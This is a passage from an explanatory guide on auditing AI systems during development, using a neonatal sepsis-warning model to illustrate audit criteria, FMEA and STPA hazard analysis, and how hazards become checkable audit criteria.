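# Auditing AI systems during development: criteria, hazard analysis and the build process

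## What an audit during development is

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an independent check of the system, or of how its developers are building it, against stated criteria, with the findings recorded. An audit during development happens while the design can still change, for instance before the team has fixed its training data or before the product has users. Accountants have long audited company books, and US law requires makers of medical devices to keep their design process auditable, as Raji, Smart and colleagues recount in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Auditing AI is recent enough that people still use the word "audit" for quite different activities.

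Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, follow the software standard IEEE 1028, under which an audit is an independent check of whether software, and the work that produced it, complies with the relevant rules. These may be laws, technical standards, plans or specifications. The auditor therefore needs criteria other than personal judgement, and these can cover how people worked as well as the software. If the criteria require a team to consult a doctor about its medical data, an auditor can fault the team for not doing so, even if the resulting model scores well.

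The rest of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Audit criteria are the requirements against which an auditor compares evidence. Audit evidence is verifiable records, statements of fact or other information relevant to the criteria. A finding is the result of the comparison and indicates conformity or nonconformity.

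A usable criterion is a statement that evidence can settle, such as "Before release, the team measured the share of missed cases separately for boys and girls, and recorded both figures." "The model should be fair" does not meet this standard. ISO also counts expectations that are only "generally implied" as requirements, which is too loose for an AI build because developers and auditors may well disagree about what is implied.

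### The sepsis-warning system

A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model that estimates how likely an infant is to have late-onset sepsis before any doctor suspects it. Newborns, especially preterm infants, pick up this severe infection from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its signs resemble those of other conditions and laboratory tests tend to confirm it late, so doctors often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which has side effects. The model is designed to raise an alarm, after which a clinician decides whether to order a blood test or start treatment. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses the project's hazards and describes the model as running in "shadow mode", producing predictions for research while clinicians diagnose without them.

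*Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (van den Berg, Medina and colleagues, 2023) is the developers' own account. They took minute-by-minute heart rate and oxygen saturation from the records of infants born at 32 weeks or earlier, and matched 292 infants who had sepsis to 1,497 controls of the same gestational age. Before matching, the median gestational age was 28.1 weeks in the sepsis group and 30.3 among the controls, so a model could have scored well just by recognising the more premature babies.

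They tried three techniques and report their main accuracy figure for logistic regression (Rismani and colleagues call the model a linear regression). Either way it is linear at heart. The model multiplies each input *x* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the products, and logistic regression then squeezes the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Anyone with access can read the weights, which makes this a far easier system to inspect than a large language model.

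At the moment when doctors first suspected sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.73, meaning a 73% chance of scoring a randomly chosen infant with sepsis above a randomly chosen control. Guessing would give 50%. The developers also replayed hourly predictions over whole hospital stays, with a limit of three alarms a day to avoid alarm fatigue, when staff stop responding because alarms are so frequent. Within that limit, the model caught at least 47% of cases before doctors suspected sepsis. This is respectable for a model that uses two vital signs, but up to 53% of cases could still get no early warning.

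### Tests, evaluations, red-teaming and risk assessments

Measuring that AUC was a model evaluation, and nobody had to decide beforehand what figure would be good enough. A test is narrower. An engineer runs part of the system on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, for example to check whether the software sounds an alarm when the score crosses the threshold. In red-teaming, people act as attackers or difficult users and look for inputs that make the system misbehave. With the sepsis model, they might feed in readings from a loose sensor. A risk assessment is mostly forecasting. Participants estimate what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is, then rank the risks.

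An auditor can use the results of all four as evidence. The auditor's own job is to compare those results with a criterion and record the outcome, though occasionally the auditor finds that nobody ran the test.

Definitions of "audit" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "assessment" for either. It treats an audit as one kind of assessment and reserves "frontier AI auditing" for reviews by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. ISO also counts a company's review of itself as an audit. This broader definition suits a system still being built, when employees may be the only people who can see the work, though how far to trust such a review is a separate question.

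### Losses, hazards and requirements

The criteria for harmful effects start from losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. In the sepsis project, the most serious loss is the death or injury of an infant. Rismani and colleagues also list lost time, damage to a doctor's credibility, breaches of patient privacy and poorer quality of care.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In a roof repair, for example, the loss would be a worker's death, and the hazard is that workers could fall from a steep, bare edge. The hazard exists whether or not anybody slips. The construction company cannot control the rain or the neighbour's roof, but it can put up a fence on the roof it is repairing. Developers likewise seldom control the conditions in which people will use their system, so they work on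 the states that they can control.

The hazards in the sepsis analysis include the physician misunderstanding the model's output and diagnosing the infection too late. The analysis covers these because the "system" includes the physician as well as the software.

Hazards differ in severity (how bad the resulting loss is) and likelihood (how probable that loss is). People often express risk as a combination of the two. Raji and colleagues compare two invented projects, a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth and a tool that screens for child abuse. A failure in the booth usually just annoys a customer. A false alarm from the screening tool can break up a family, and a missed case can lead to a child's death. The screening tool therefore needs much more scrutiny, even if both systems make mistakes at the same rate.

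A safety requirement is a condition that the system or its developers must meet to prevent a hazard or limit the damage. It can be technical, such as leaving a certain variable out of the data, or organisational, such as a rule about who must talk to whom before a model goes forward. Analysts use structured methods to derive requirements from losses, chiefly failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

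### How a system can meet its specification and still do harm

Engineers already check software against a specification, but a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an example from safety engineering, a power plant that reliably produces electricity while polluting.

Their smile detector has the same problem on a smaller scale. It could recognise smiles as accurately as the contract demands, yet the booth's camera would never fire for some autistic people, who do not smile in the way the developers expected, or for people from cultures where a photograph calls for a formal face. The detector would still meet its specification because the specification did not cover these customers.

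Rismani and colleagues point out that in the sepsis project, the alert model alone could pass an accuracy or fairness check while an infant still comes to harm because a clinician overtrusts or misreads an imperfect alert. The absence of an alert is also dangerous, because a doctor who has come to rely on the alarm may take it to mean that the baby is healthy. According to the developers' own figures, infants who have sepsis often trigger no alert before clinicians suspect it.

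### The stages of an AI build

Most of these problems are easy to fix at a particular stage of development. The stages below overlap in practice, and teams return to earlier ones. The fourth stage applies only to general-purpose models such as chatbots, so it isn't needed for the sepsis model.

| Stage | What happens | A decision that is cheap now and costly later |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The team decides what the system is for and whether to build it at all | Which infants the sepsis model will serve. Adding older babies later means new records, new training and new evaluation |
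| Data | The team collects, cleans and labels examples | Whether to leave out variables that reveal a doctor's existing suspicion. Later, every result that rests on them is in doubt |
| Training | An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to fit the data | What the training rewards, such as overall accuracy or early detection. Changing it means training again |
| Later training that shapes behaviour | Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers | The written guidance for the raters. Once thousands of ratings follow it, a correction means collecting new ones |
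| Integration into a product | Engineers connect the model to other software and to working routines | Whether doctors may ignore the alarm or must act on it. After rollout, a change means new protocols and new staff training |
| Use inside the company | Staff put the system to work before, or instead of, a release | Which internal systems a model may alter. Daily work soon comes to depend on that access |
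| Release | People outside the company get access | Whether to publish the model's weights. Anyone can then copy them, and the developer cannot call them back |
| Updates | Developers retrain the model, change the software around it or extend its uses | Which changes cancel earlier audit findings. Without a rule, nobody knows which findings still hold |

Mistakes in the data decision are easy to make and hard to spot afterwards. Suppose the records include a drug that doctors start when they suspect sepsis. A model trained on those records would learn to detect the doctor's suspicion. It would do very well in evaluation but give the doctor no new information in use. Van den Berg and colleagues deliberately excluded such variables. At the data stage, correcting the mistake only requires deleting a column. An outside tester who sees only the finished model's scores would have little chance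 of finding it.

Release is also an imperfect dividing line between development and use. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm without ever leaving the company, so they want auditors to cover internal use. Development also continues after launch, and they warn that changes to a model, the software around it or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Rismani and colleagues found in their cases that retraining, updates or wider use can make safeguards designed for an earlier version inadequate.

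### The case for auditing before launch

When Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020, outside audits of AI tended to come after launch. One had found large gaps in automated facial analysis between the error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes another, in which the news organisation ProPublica found bias against defendants of colour in COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict reoffending. Audits like these made the public far more aware of the problem, but they examined systems whose errors had already affected people.

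Auditing late also limits what an auditor can learn. Outsiders could typically see only a model's outputs, because companies guard training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. An auditor involved in the build can examine both. After launch, a fault can be difficult or impossible to trace. It is also awkward to repair, because a machine-learning model blends its data together and fixing one fault changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. Before launch, the product team can still redesign the product, or drop it if the risks outweigh the benefits. Verma and colleagues add that audits after deployment can delay repairs while harmful effects spread.

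Raji and colleagues call the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", the opposite of how AI teams like to work, but they think slowing down is worthwhile in high-stakes uses. They support this mostly by analogy with aerospace, medicine and finance, and they demonstrate their own procedure, SMACTR, on imaginary clients. They do not compare projects that had an early audit with projects that did not.

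Better evidence has since come from Brundage and colleagues, who report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety issues when testing models before deployment, and that the developers addressed these issues before release. Early checks by outsiders can therefore find fixable problems in the largest models, though nobody knows how many they miss. The practice has spread slowly, and most third-party assessments in early 2026 still relied on public information and public products. Some faults will appear only once real users arrive, so early audits should supplement later checks rather than replace them.

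### From loss to fix

The ideas form a chain: loss, hazard, cause, requirement, criterion, evidence, finding, fix. Alarm fatigue in the sepsis project is an example. The loss is an infant's death or injury, and the hazard is that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late. One cause that Rismani and colleagues identify is a stream of false or low-value alarms, which leads clinicians to ignore or disable the alerts. The requirement is that alarms stay rare enough for staff to keep responding. A criterion might be that the model raises no more than three alarms a day in a replay of complete hospital stays. The log of the replay is the evidence, and based on the developers' published figures, the finding would be that the model conforms.

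The developers could also meet that criterion by switching the model off. A second criterion should therefore set the minimum share of cases that the model must catch before a doctor suspects anything. Suppose the hospital's doctors had asked for 60%. The reported 47% would fall short, the auditor would record a nonconformity, and the developers would need a fix, perhaps adding a third vital sign as an input. That would be a new decision about data with its own hazards, so the auditor would have to follow the chain again from the beginning.

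## Carrying out a hazard analysis and checking its quality

The alarm-fatigue example started from a hazard that somebody had already spotted. To find hazards, a team carries out a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could lead to a loss. Researchers who want to bring safety engineering into AI mostly propose FMEA or STPA. In FMEA, analysts ask how each part of a system, or each step of a process, could fail. In STPA, they start from the losses and work back through the people, organisations and software that direct one another.

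### FMEA and its scores

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, first on military technology. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied it to image generators, and the same procedure is easy to apply to the sepsis model.

The analyst first lists the steps. A bedside monitor records heart rate and oxygen saturation, software turns the readings into a score, an alarm sounds if the score crosses a threshold, and a clinician responds. The analyst then lists the ways each step can go wrong, called failure modes. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues sorted theirs into four kinds, which are useful prompts for making this list. The alarm could fail completely, or it could work partially, catching some infants with sepsis and missing others. It could also do too much by sounding too often, or do something unintended, such as responding to how premature a baby is.

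Next to each failure mode the analyst writes its effect, its cause and the control that would reveal it, then gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (*S*) measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence (*O*) how likely the cause is. Detection (*D*) runs the other way from what its name suggests, with 10 for a failure that staff would probably not notice. The product is the risk priority number:

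RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The rows below are illustrative, with invented scores.

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm for an infant with sepsis | Treatment starts hours late | The monitor feed drops out and the software reuses old, normal readings | A screen shows the age of the last reading | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Alarm for a healthy infant | An unnecessary blood test | A loose sensor gives false readings | A nurse checks the sensor | 4 | 9 | 3 | 108 |
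| Score arrives late | The alarm is delayed | The server is overloaded | An automatic timing check | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 |

The top two rows tie at 108, though leaving a sick baby untreated is worse than pricking a healthy baby's heel. Fifteen combinations of scores give 108, with severities from 2 to 9. The scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. It is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If one member of the team argues the first row's occurrence down from 3 to 2, its RPN falls to 72 and the needless blood test becomes the top priority.

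In 2019 the American and German car-industry groups AIAG and VDA replaced the risk priority number (RPN) in their joint FMEA handbook with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. A team looks up the priority in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Severity alone still doesn't determine the rating, so an auditor should read down the severity column before looking at any combined score.

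Occurrence is particularly hard to score in software. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, point out that a failure's probability means little unless the failure is random, and that software and people do not fail at random. The fault in the first row will happen every time the feed drops out and never otherwise, so the analyst is really estimating how often the feed drops out. A new ward with different monitors could suddenly change that rate.

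Leveson and Thomas raise the more basic objection that accidents can happen when every part works. A car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the whole ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the device would probably not have listed this, because the device worked as designed. The same kind of problem arises when a doctor takes a sepsis alarm's silence as reassurance.

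### STPA on the sepsis-warning system

STPA treats safety as a control problem. Somebody or something has to keep the system out of dangerous states, and analysts look for ways this control could be inadequate. The analysis has four steps, and Rismani and colleagues have published the results of all four for the sepsis project.

The analysts begin by identifying losses and system boundaries. A system boundary encloses the part of the world that the developers, or the people they work with, have some control over. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries, around data collection and processing, model development and evaluation, and clinical use. They identified five losses, ranging from the death or injury of an infant to loss of quality, which appears only in the paper's supplement.

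They then listed hazards inside each boundary and linked every hazard to the losses it could cause. One data hazard is a training set with variables that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. They linked it to injury, reputation and quality, but not to time or privacy. The development hazards include a model that nobody can interpret. A third hazard in clinical use, besides the misunderstood output and the late diagnosis, is that the physician wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics.

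The second step is to draw a control diagram. A controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions and constrains something else, called the controlled process. Control actions, such as orders and settings, run down the diagram, and feedback runs up. Every controller has a way of deciding and a picture of the situation it is trying to control. In a person this picture is called a mental model, and it can be wrong.

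Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams for clinical use because the structure depends on the hospital's rules. If physicians are free to ignore the alarm, the physician sits at the top, with one control action going to the laboratory (order a blood culture) and another to the infant (diagnose and prescribe). In this case the alarm is feedback, like a thermometer reading.

If the hospital requires doctors to act on every alarm, the software becomes a controller because it now restricts what they may do, even though its code hasn't changed. It moves to the top of the diagram, and the alarm becomes a third control action. A doctor who may dismiss a false alarm can keep it from affecting the baby, but if the rules require a blood test, the false alarm leads directly to one. The data scientist who chose the alarm threshold has then in effect decided which babies are tested. Real wards may fall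 somewhere in between, for example if doctors can ignore an alarm but must later explain why, so it is safer to draw both versions of the diagram.

In the third step the analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing, harmful when given, badly timed, or of the wrong length. Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions in clinical use. Arranged by those four questions, they look like this:

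| Control action | Missing | Harmful when given | Badly timed | Wrong length or amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician orders a blood culture | No order when the infant needs one | Unnecessary order | Too late or too early | Does not apply to a single order |
| Physician diagnoses and prescribes | No treatment for an infant with sepsis | Treatment based on a misread alert | Too late or too early | *No published entry* |
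| Warning system raises an alarm | No alarm at high risk | False alarm | Late alarm | Too many alarms |

A course of antibiotics lasts for days, so a doctor could stop it too soon or continue it too long. The published summary mentions neither case, which leaves one cell of the grid empty, even though the side effects of antibiotics are one of the reasons for the project. Anyone who fills in the grid would come across the question, which is the main practical advantage of having one.

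A complete entry has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and the hazard. For example, "The warning system does not raise an alarm when an infant's readings indicate sepsis that no doctor suspects, so the physician diagnoses it too late" is specific enough to trace back to a loss and forward to a cause, whereas "The alarm fails" is too vague to use.

In the fourth step, analysts identify the causes and describe them as loss scenarios. Google, which uses STPA on its own software, conveniently divides the search into four parts: the controller may behave wrongly, it may get wrong feedback or none, its command may never arrive, or the controlled process may not respond as it should. Suppose a case of sepsis is missed under the rule that doctors must follow the alarm. The threshold may be too high, or the software may be using old readings. The alarm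 may go to a pager that nobody is carrying, or the doctor may have stopped reacting to alarms after a week of false ones.

The published scenarios also include failures during development. In one, the team that prepares the data never asks physicians which variables make sense. In another, the developers simulate clinical use with idealised data and wrong assumptions about how clinicians behave, so the model appears to perform better than it would on a ward. Each scenario suggests a safety requirement. For example, the team might have to review the variables with a neonatal specialist before training. The next step after the analysis is to turn these requirements into audit criteria.

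### The PHASE study

The sepsis analysis is one of three that Rismani and colleagues carried out to see whether STPA works on AI. They drew on the three analyses to write a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). The second analysis covers a Canadian research project in which a program learns by trial and reward how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give people with diabetes. The third covers image generators that artists use for storyboards. The cases differ in how much control a person has. A doctor makes the final decision about sepsis, nobody approves each dose of insulin, and the artist uses the generator as a tool.

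The cases also draw on very different amounts of information. For sepsis, the lead author relied mainly on the developers' published paper and talked to two experts who had worked on the model. For insulin, she met with two reinforcement-learning researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants.

The losses fall into three kinds. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury and damage to property. Performance-related losses include lost time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses are harms to people's rights, identity or social position, such as the loss of patient privacy in the sepsis case or the loss of diversity in generated images. An engineer accustomed to aircraft might leave out sociotechnical losses, so under PHASE analysts should consult the affected communities,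 regulations and existing lists of social harms.

PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA mostly unchanged. Apart from the broader losses, the main change is that PHASE draws the boundaries around the work of building and using a model. The developers choose the data and the tests, but they have much less control over what the model learns from them. PHASE also lets a component switch between controller and controlled process, as the sepsis alarm does, and adds a class of loss scenario for safeguards that are no longer adequate because the model has changed.

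Analysts need to take extra care when setting the boundary of a hazard analysis for a general-purpose model. "Use of the image generator" covers so many activities that an analyst can't tell which hazards anyone could control. Rismani and colleagues therefore narrowed the boundary to producing and sharing a storyboard for a video. Within it, the artist's prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish are all points of control. But the analysis then covers only storyboards, and somebody has to decide which other uses to analyze separately.

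The study provides limited evidence. The lead author performed the analyses, wrote the guideline from them and, with her co-authors, judged what it had achieved. They checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and improved the guideline after trying it with graduate students. But a hospital cannot learn from these checks whether another team would find the same hazards, or whether the listed hazards are the ones that will hurt somebody. The authors acknowledge that an analyst's values affect the result, and recommend that several different analysts do the work and compare their lists.

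### Google's experience

Google has used STPA on a much larger scale, though on reliability problems in ordinary software. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* describes a program called a quota rightsizer. Each of Google's internal services has a quota of computing resources, and the rightsizer reduces the quota if the service regularly uses less than that. The obvious unsafe control action is to cut the quota below what the service needs.

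Engineers had put a lot of work into how the rightsizer calculated a new quota. When they examined it with STPA, they noticed that much less thought had gone into the feedback, a complicated estimate of how much each service was using. If that estimate was too low, the rightsizer would give the service too small a quota even though it was working as designed. This happened in 2021. As a safeguard, the system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it didn't notify anyone that a reduction was pending. The quota was eventually cut, which caused a significant outage.

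Nobody prevented that outage, so the example illustrates the method but does not prove that it works. Google also reports that its analyses, which took some engineer-weeks each, have found hundreds of scenarios before they led to outages. It does not report how many of those scenarios would have occurred, or how many a different method would have found.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of the company's early pilot. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Preventing four major incidents would be well worth that much labour, but this judgement was made in hindsight, and it is easier to recognise the cause of an outage after it has happened.

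Learning the method takes more effort than the pilot suggests. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that a two-day course was too short to teach people to draw a useful control diagram, mainly because they struggled to find the right level of detail. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered turned up. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. If this is typical of a company with in-house experts, a hospital research team should not expect to learn the method from a handbook.

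### What the two methods find, and when to use them

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every cause that the traditional methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. However, they developed STPA, and their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. For details, it refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops.

In a small comparison by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, the lead author applied both FMEA and STPA to the development and use of an image generator. For the preparation of training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For combining several models into a product, the counts were 14 and 16. Each analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours with either method.

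The two methods identified similar numbers of hazards, but not all the same ones. Both identified a filter meant to remove foreign words that also removes new English ones, which could exclude the social groups that coin them. Only STPA identified the hazard that the team responsible for ethical requirements delivers them too late for the product team to build the filters. FMEA missed this because it examines the steps that the data goes through, which don't include communication between teams.

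This gives STPA a modest advantage. The same person did both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other, and none of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They call the work a proof of concept and did not attempt a complete analysis.

FMEA is a good choice when the parts are known and can fail independently. In the sepsis project, these parts are the monitors, the data feed and the server, and a team could cover them in a day or two. STPA takes more training, but it is worth it when people and software control one another and the possible losses are severe. If the hospital could use only one method, it should choose STPA, because the sepsis model is simple and most of its dangers come from the choice of data and from what doctors do with the alarm. For the photo booth's smile detector, an afternoon with a list of failure modes would probably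 be enough.

An analysis doesn't have to cover everything at once. Mylius suggests starting with the most serious losses, and notes that much of an STPA can be reused for the next product. An STPA can also be quick with an experienced facilitator. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) mentions that the US Air Force applied STPA in one to two weeks, before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI.

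### Auditing the analysis

A team can use the right terms without doing the analysis. Thomas and Young audited a US government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. They reviewed the diagrams and hazard lists, interviewed the team and its sponsors, and scored the project against SAE J3307, a standard for STPA published in March 2025. Of 70 items, 57 scored 0 because the team had not addressed them, ten scored 1, one scored 2, and none scored the maximum of 3. The other two did not apply.

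The team's engineers were talented and highly educated, but according to the auditors they lacked an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviews and participation. This verdict should be treated with care, because the standard came out only when the project was well under way, and Thomas, as a co-developer of STPA, had an interest in finding that the method was not to blame. Still, the project skipped most of the required activities, so it provides little evidence about whether STPA works.

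An auditor should therefore first ask who took part, and check interviews and attendance records as well as the title page. On the sepsis project, the auditor would want the participants to include a facilitator who has run a hazard analysis before, the people who built the model, and clinicians who work on the ward. The published analysis, intended as a case study and based on a paper and conversations with two experts, would not be enough for a system about to go into use.

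The size of a hazard analysis is a poor guide to its quality. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses a language model that searches managers' weekly reports for risks affecting several customers of the Aerospace Corporation, a US space research organisation. It presents 13 control structures, 155 loss scenarios and more than 100 mitigations. Thirty-nine of the scenarios came from applying the same three questions to every structure, which is thorough but can become mechanical. One of the most useful items is a simple hazard from the start of the process. Managers may leave bad news out of their reports, and then no model can find it.

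It is more informative to pick a few losses and follow their links by hand, which can reveal errors that are easy to correct. In the sepsis analysis, one scenario concerns a model that treats some groups of patients unfairly. The analysis links this scenario to "equity (L5)", but L5 on its list of losses is loss of quality, and equity isn't on the list. An auditor who followed this link would find that unfair treatment has no loss of its own, so nobody has to show that it is under control. For the insulin model, one table lists the hazard of too large a dose twice and omits too small a dose, although the text above it includes both.

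The auditor should also ask whether the people who could be harmed, or who will have to live with the system, had a say. Rismani and colleagues name nurses and parents as stakeholders in the sepsis project but leave them out of the clinical diagram "for simplicity". That is reasonable in a first draft but would be a serious gap in a final version, since nurses are likely to be the ones who reattach a loose sensor or hear the alarm first, and a parent at the bedside may notice a change before the monitor detects it. In the image-generator study, artists raised creativity and the preservation of their own reputation and identity, which a team of engineers could easily have overlooked. However, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues concede that interviewing people beforehand involves them less than having them take part in the analysis.

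A hazard analysis should also cover foreseeable misuse explicitly. In a worked example on COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, the PHASE guideline lists a judge's misuse of the prediction as a separate hazard. None of the three clinical hazards for sepsis covers misuse. A doctor might use the model on babies born at full term, though the developers trained it on infants born at 32 weeks or earlier. Staff on a busy ward might skip an examination because no alarm has sounded. Neither requires bad intentions, and the developers can anticipate both. Finding misuse that nobody could reasonably have predicted requires other kinds of search.

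Data collection is easy to miss because many analysts begin with the finished system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and only two modelled development as well as operation. An analysis of operation alone can show that a car brakes too late, but not that the training data contained too few wet roads. The sepsis analysis does better because it has a boundary devoted to data. However, although loss of privacy is on its list, the diagram for that boundary omits whoever enforces the hospital's privacy rules, so the auditor should ask for that person's name.

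Lastly, the analysis needs a written list of the events that would reopen it. PHASE advises an update whenever the control diagram changes. For the sepsis model, that would include leaving shadow mode, adding a new vital sign or connecting the alarm to other hospital software. The list should also include retraining and use on a new group of infants, even if the diagram stays the same. It should also cover a decision by hospital managers that doctors must follow the alarm. The developers might never hear about that decision, because it requires no change to their software, so someone on the clinical side has to be responsible for telling them.

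## Turning hazard analysis results into audit criteria

A hazard analysis produces a list of things that could go wrong. Someone then has to rewrite the list as statements an auditor can check against evidence. Rismani and colleagues' guideline ends with loss scenarios and leaves the safety requirements to whoever applies it, so the sepsis criteria below start from their hazards but use illustrative wording and numbers.

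The hazards first need better labels, because the numbering restarts in each of the three boundaries and "H3" can mean mislabelled data, inadequate testing of the model or a late diagnosis. The labels D3, M3 and C3, for data, model development and clinical use, are safer.

### From a hazard to a criterion

The analyst first inverts each hazard into a constraint. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, a hazard consists of a system, an unsafe condition and links to losses. The analyst replaces the unsafe condition with the condition that must hold, then links the constraint to the hazard. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep minimum separation", and C3 becomes "physicians must diagnose late-onset sepsis early enough for treatment to work". The analyst can add a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if a diagnosis is late, staff must notice that the infant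 is getting worse and start treatment".

The two sepsis constraints deliberately don't mention an alarm or a model, because a constraint that names a solution can make people overlook better ones. For example, more frequent examinations by nurses might help these infants as much as the software.

Next, the team assigns the constraint to the people and components that can enforce it. For C3, the warning system has to raise alarms, an engineer has to keep readings flowing from the bedside monitors, and physicians have to examine infants even when no alarm has sounded. The control diagram helps because it shows who has authority over what. For example, a data scientist can lower the alarm threshold but can't make a physician examine an infant.

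The unsafe control actions then make the wording of the criteria more precise. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sentence pattern for each type of unsafe control action, and the last column shows these patterns applied to the sepsis alarm.

| Type of unsafe control action | Pattern | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | X shall provide Y when D | The system shall raise an alarm when an infant's score crosses the threshold |
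| Harmful when given | X shall not provide Y when E | The system shall not raise an alarm on readings from a detached sensor |
| Badly timed | X shall provide Y within F seconds of G | The system shall raise the alarm within 60 seconds of the score crossing the threshold |
| Wrong length | X shall stop providing Y within H seconds of J | The alarm shall stop within 5 seconds of a nurse acknowledging it |

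"Too many alarms", one of the unsafe control actions in the sepsis analysis, doesn't fit any of these patterns well, since each alarm may be reasonable on its own. Its criterion needs to limit the number of alarms per day. Several patterns also have blanks for numbers that may still be unknown. The *STPA Handbook* uses "TBD" there, which is better than inventing a number to complete the sentence.

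A loss scenario explains why the unsafe control action might happen, so it leads to a more specific requirement. Suppose the monitor feed drops out and the software keeps using old, normal readings. The requirement could be: "The warning system shall not calculate a score from readings more than two minutes old, and shall tell staff when it has no current score." The first half removes the cause, and the second limits the harm if readings are missing. Requirements can take many other forms. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) mentions interface changes, time limits, confirmation steps and staff procedures.

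To check this requirement, an auditor still needs a criterion that specifies what to look at. Anyone with a stopwatch could apply this one: "In 20 trials on the ward's own monitors, with the feed cut at a random moment, the screen shows 'no current score' within three minutes every time."

### What a usable criterion contains

The sentence about the 20 trials is only part of the record. The full entry might look like this:

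| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | C3, late diagnosis |
| Requirement | No score from readings more than two minutes old, and a message when there is no current score |
| Measure | Time from the loss of the feed to the message |
| Pass mark | Three minutes or less in all 20 trials |
| Evidence | Video of the trials and the software's log |
| Build stage | Integration, before clinicians see any alarms |
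| Owner | The engineer responsible for the monitor connection |
| On failure | The alarm stays off until the engineer has fixed the fault and repeated all 20 trials |

The owner of each criterion should be someone who can change whatever fails. The team should decide what happens on failure before anyone runs the test, because afterwards they will be under pressure to meet a launch date and will find reasons to accept 19 passes out of 20.

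Even a good machine-learning model is sometimes wrong, so its criteria need a more careful measure than the stopwatch test. A model would fail the criterion "The model shall raise an alarm when an infant has sepsis" at its first missed case. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a template that includes, besides a metric and a threshold, the conditions in which the requirement applies, the number of inputs over which to measure it, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence required.

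The meaning of an error-rate criterion depends on how many inputs the system scores for each patient. Suppose a criterion allows false alarms in 10% of healthy cases. If a case is a whole hospital stay, one healthy infant in ten has a false alarm. If a case is an hourly score, each healthy infant has an average of 2.4 false alarms a day.

The evidence must also be of a kind that can show whether a criterion is met. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria from four safety publications that apply to self-driving cars and compares them with what six methods of explaining a model can produce. Some of the criteria require a chain from cause to effect. SHAP, a popular method, produces a ranked list of the inputs that most influenced the model, and improving the ranking would not turn it into a chain. The paper concedes that other readings of the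 standards would favor causal methods less.

The same problem arises with D4, the hazard of variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion. The model's weights show how heavily it relies on a variable, but not why the variable is in the records. To find that out, the auditor needs somebody who knows how the ward fills in its records.

### Outcomes, safeguards and process

There are four kinds of audit criteria, each based on a different part of the hazard analysis. Outcome criteria are based on the lists of losses and hazards, and measure how often these occur. An example is the share of infants with sepsis who trigger an alarm before a doctor suspects anything. Most outcome criteria measure hazards because there are usually too few deaths or injuries to count during development, and nobody should wait for them to happen.

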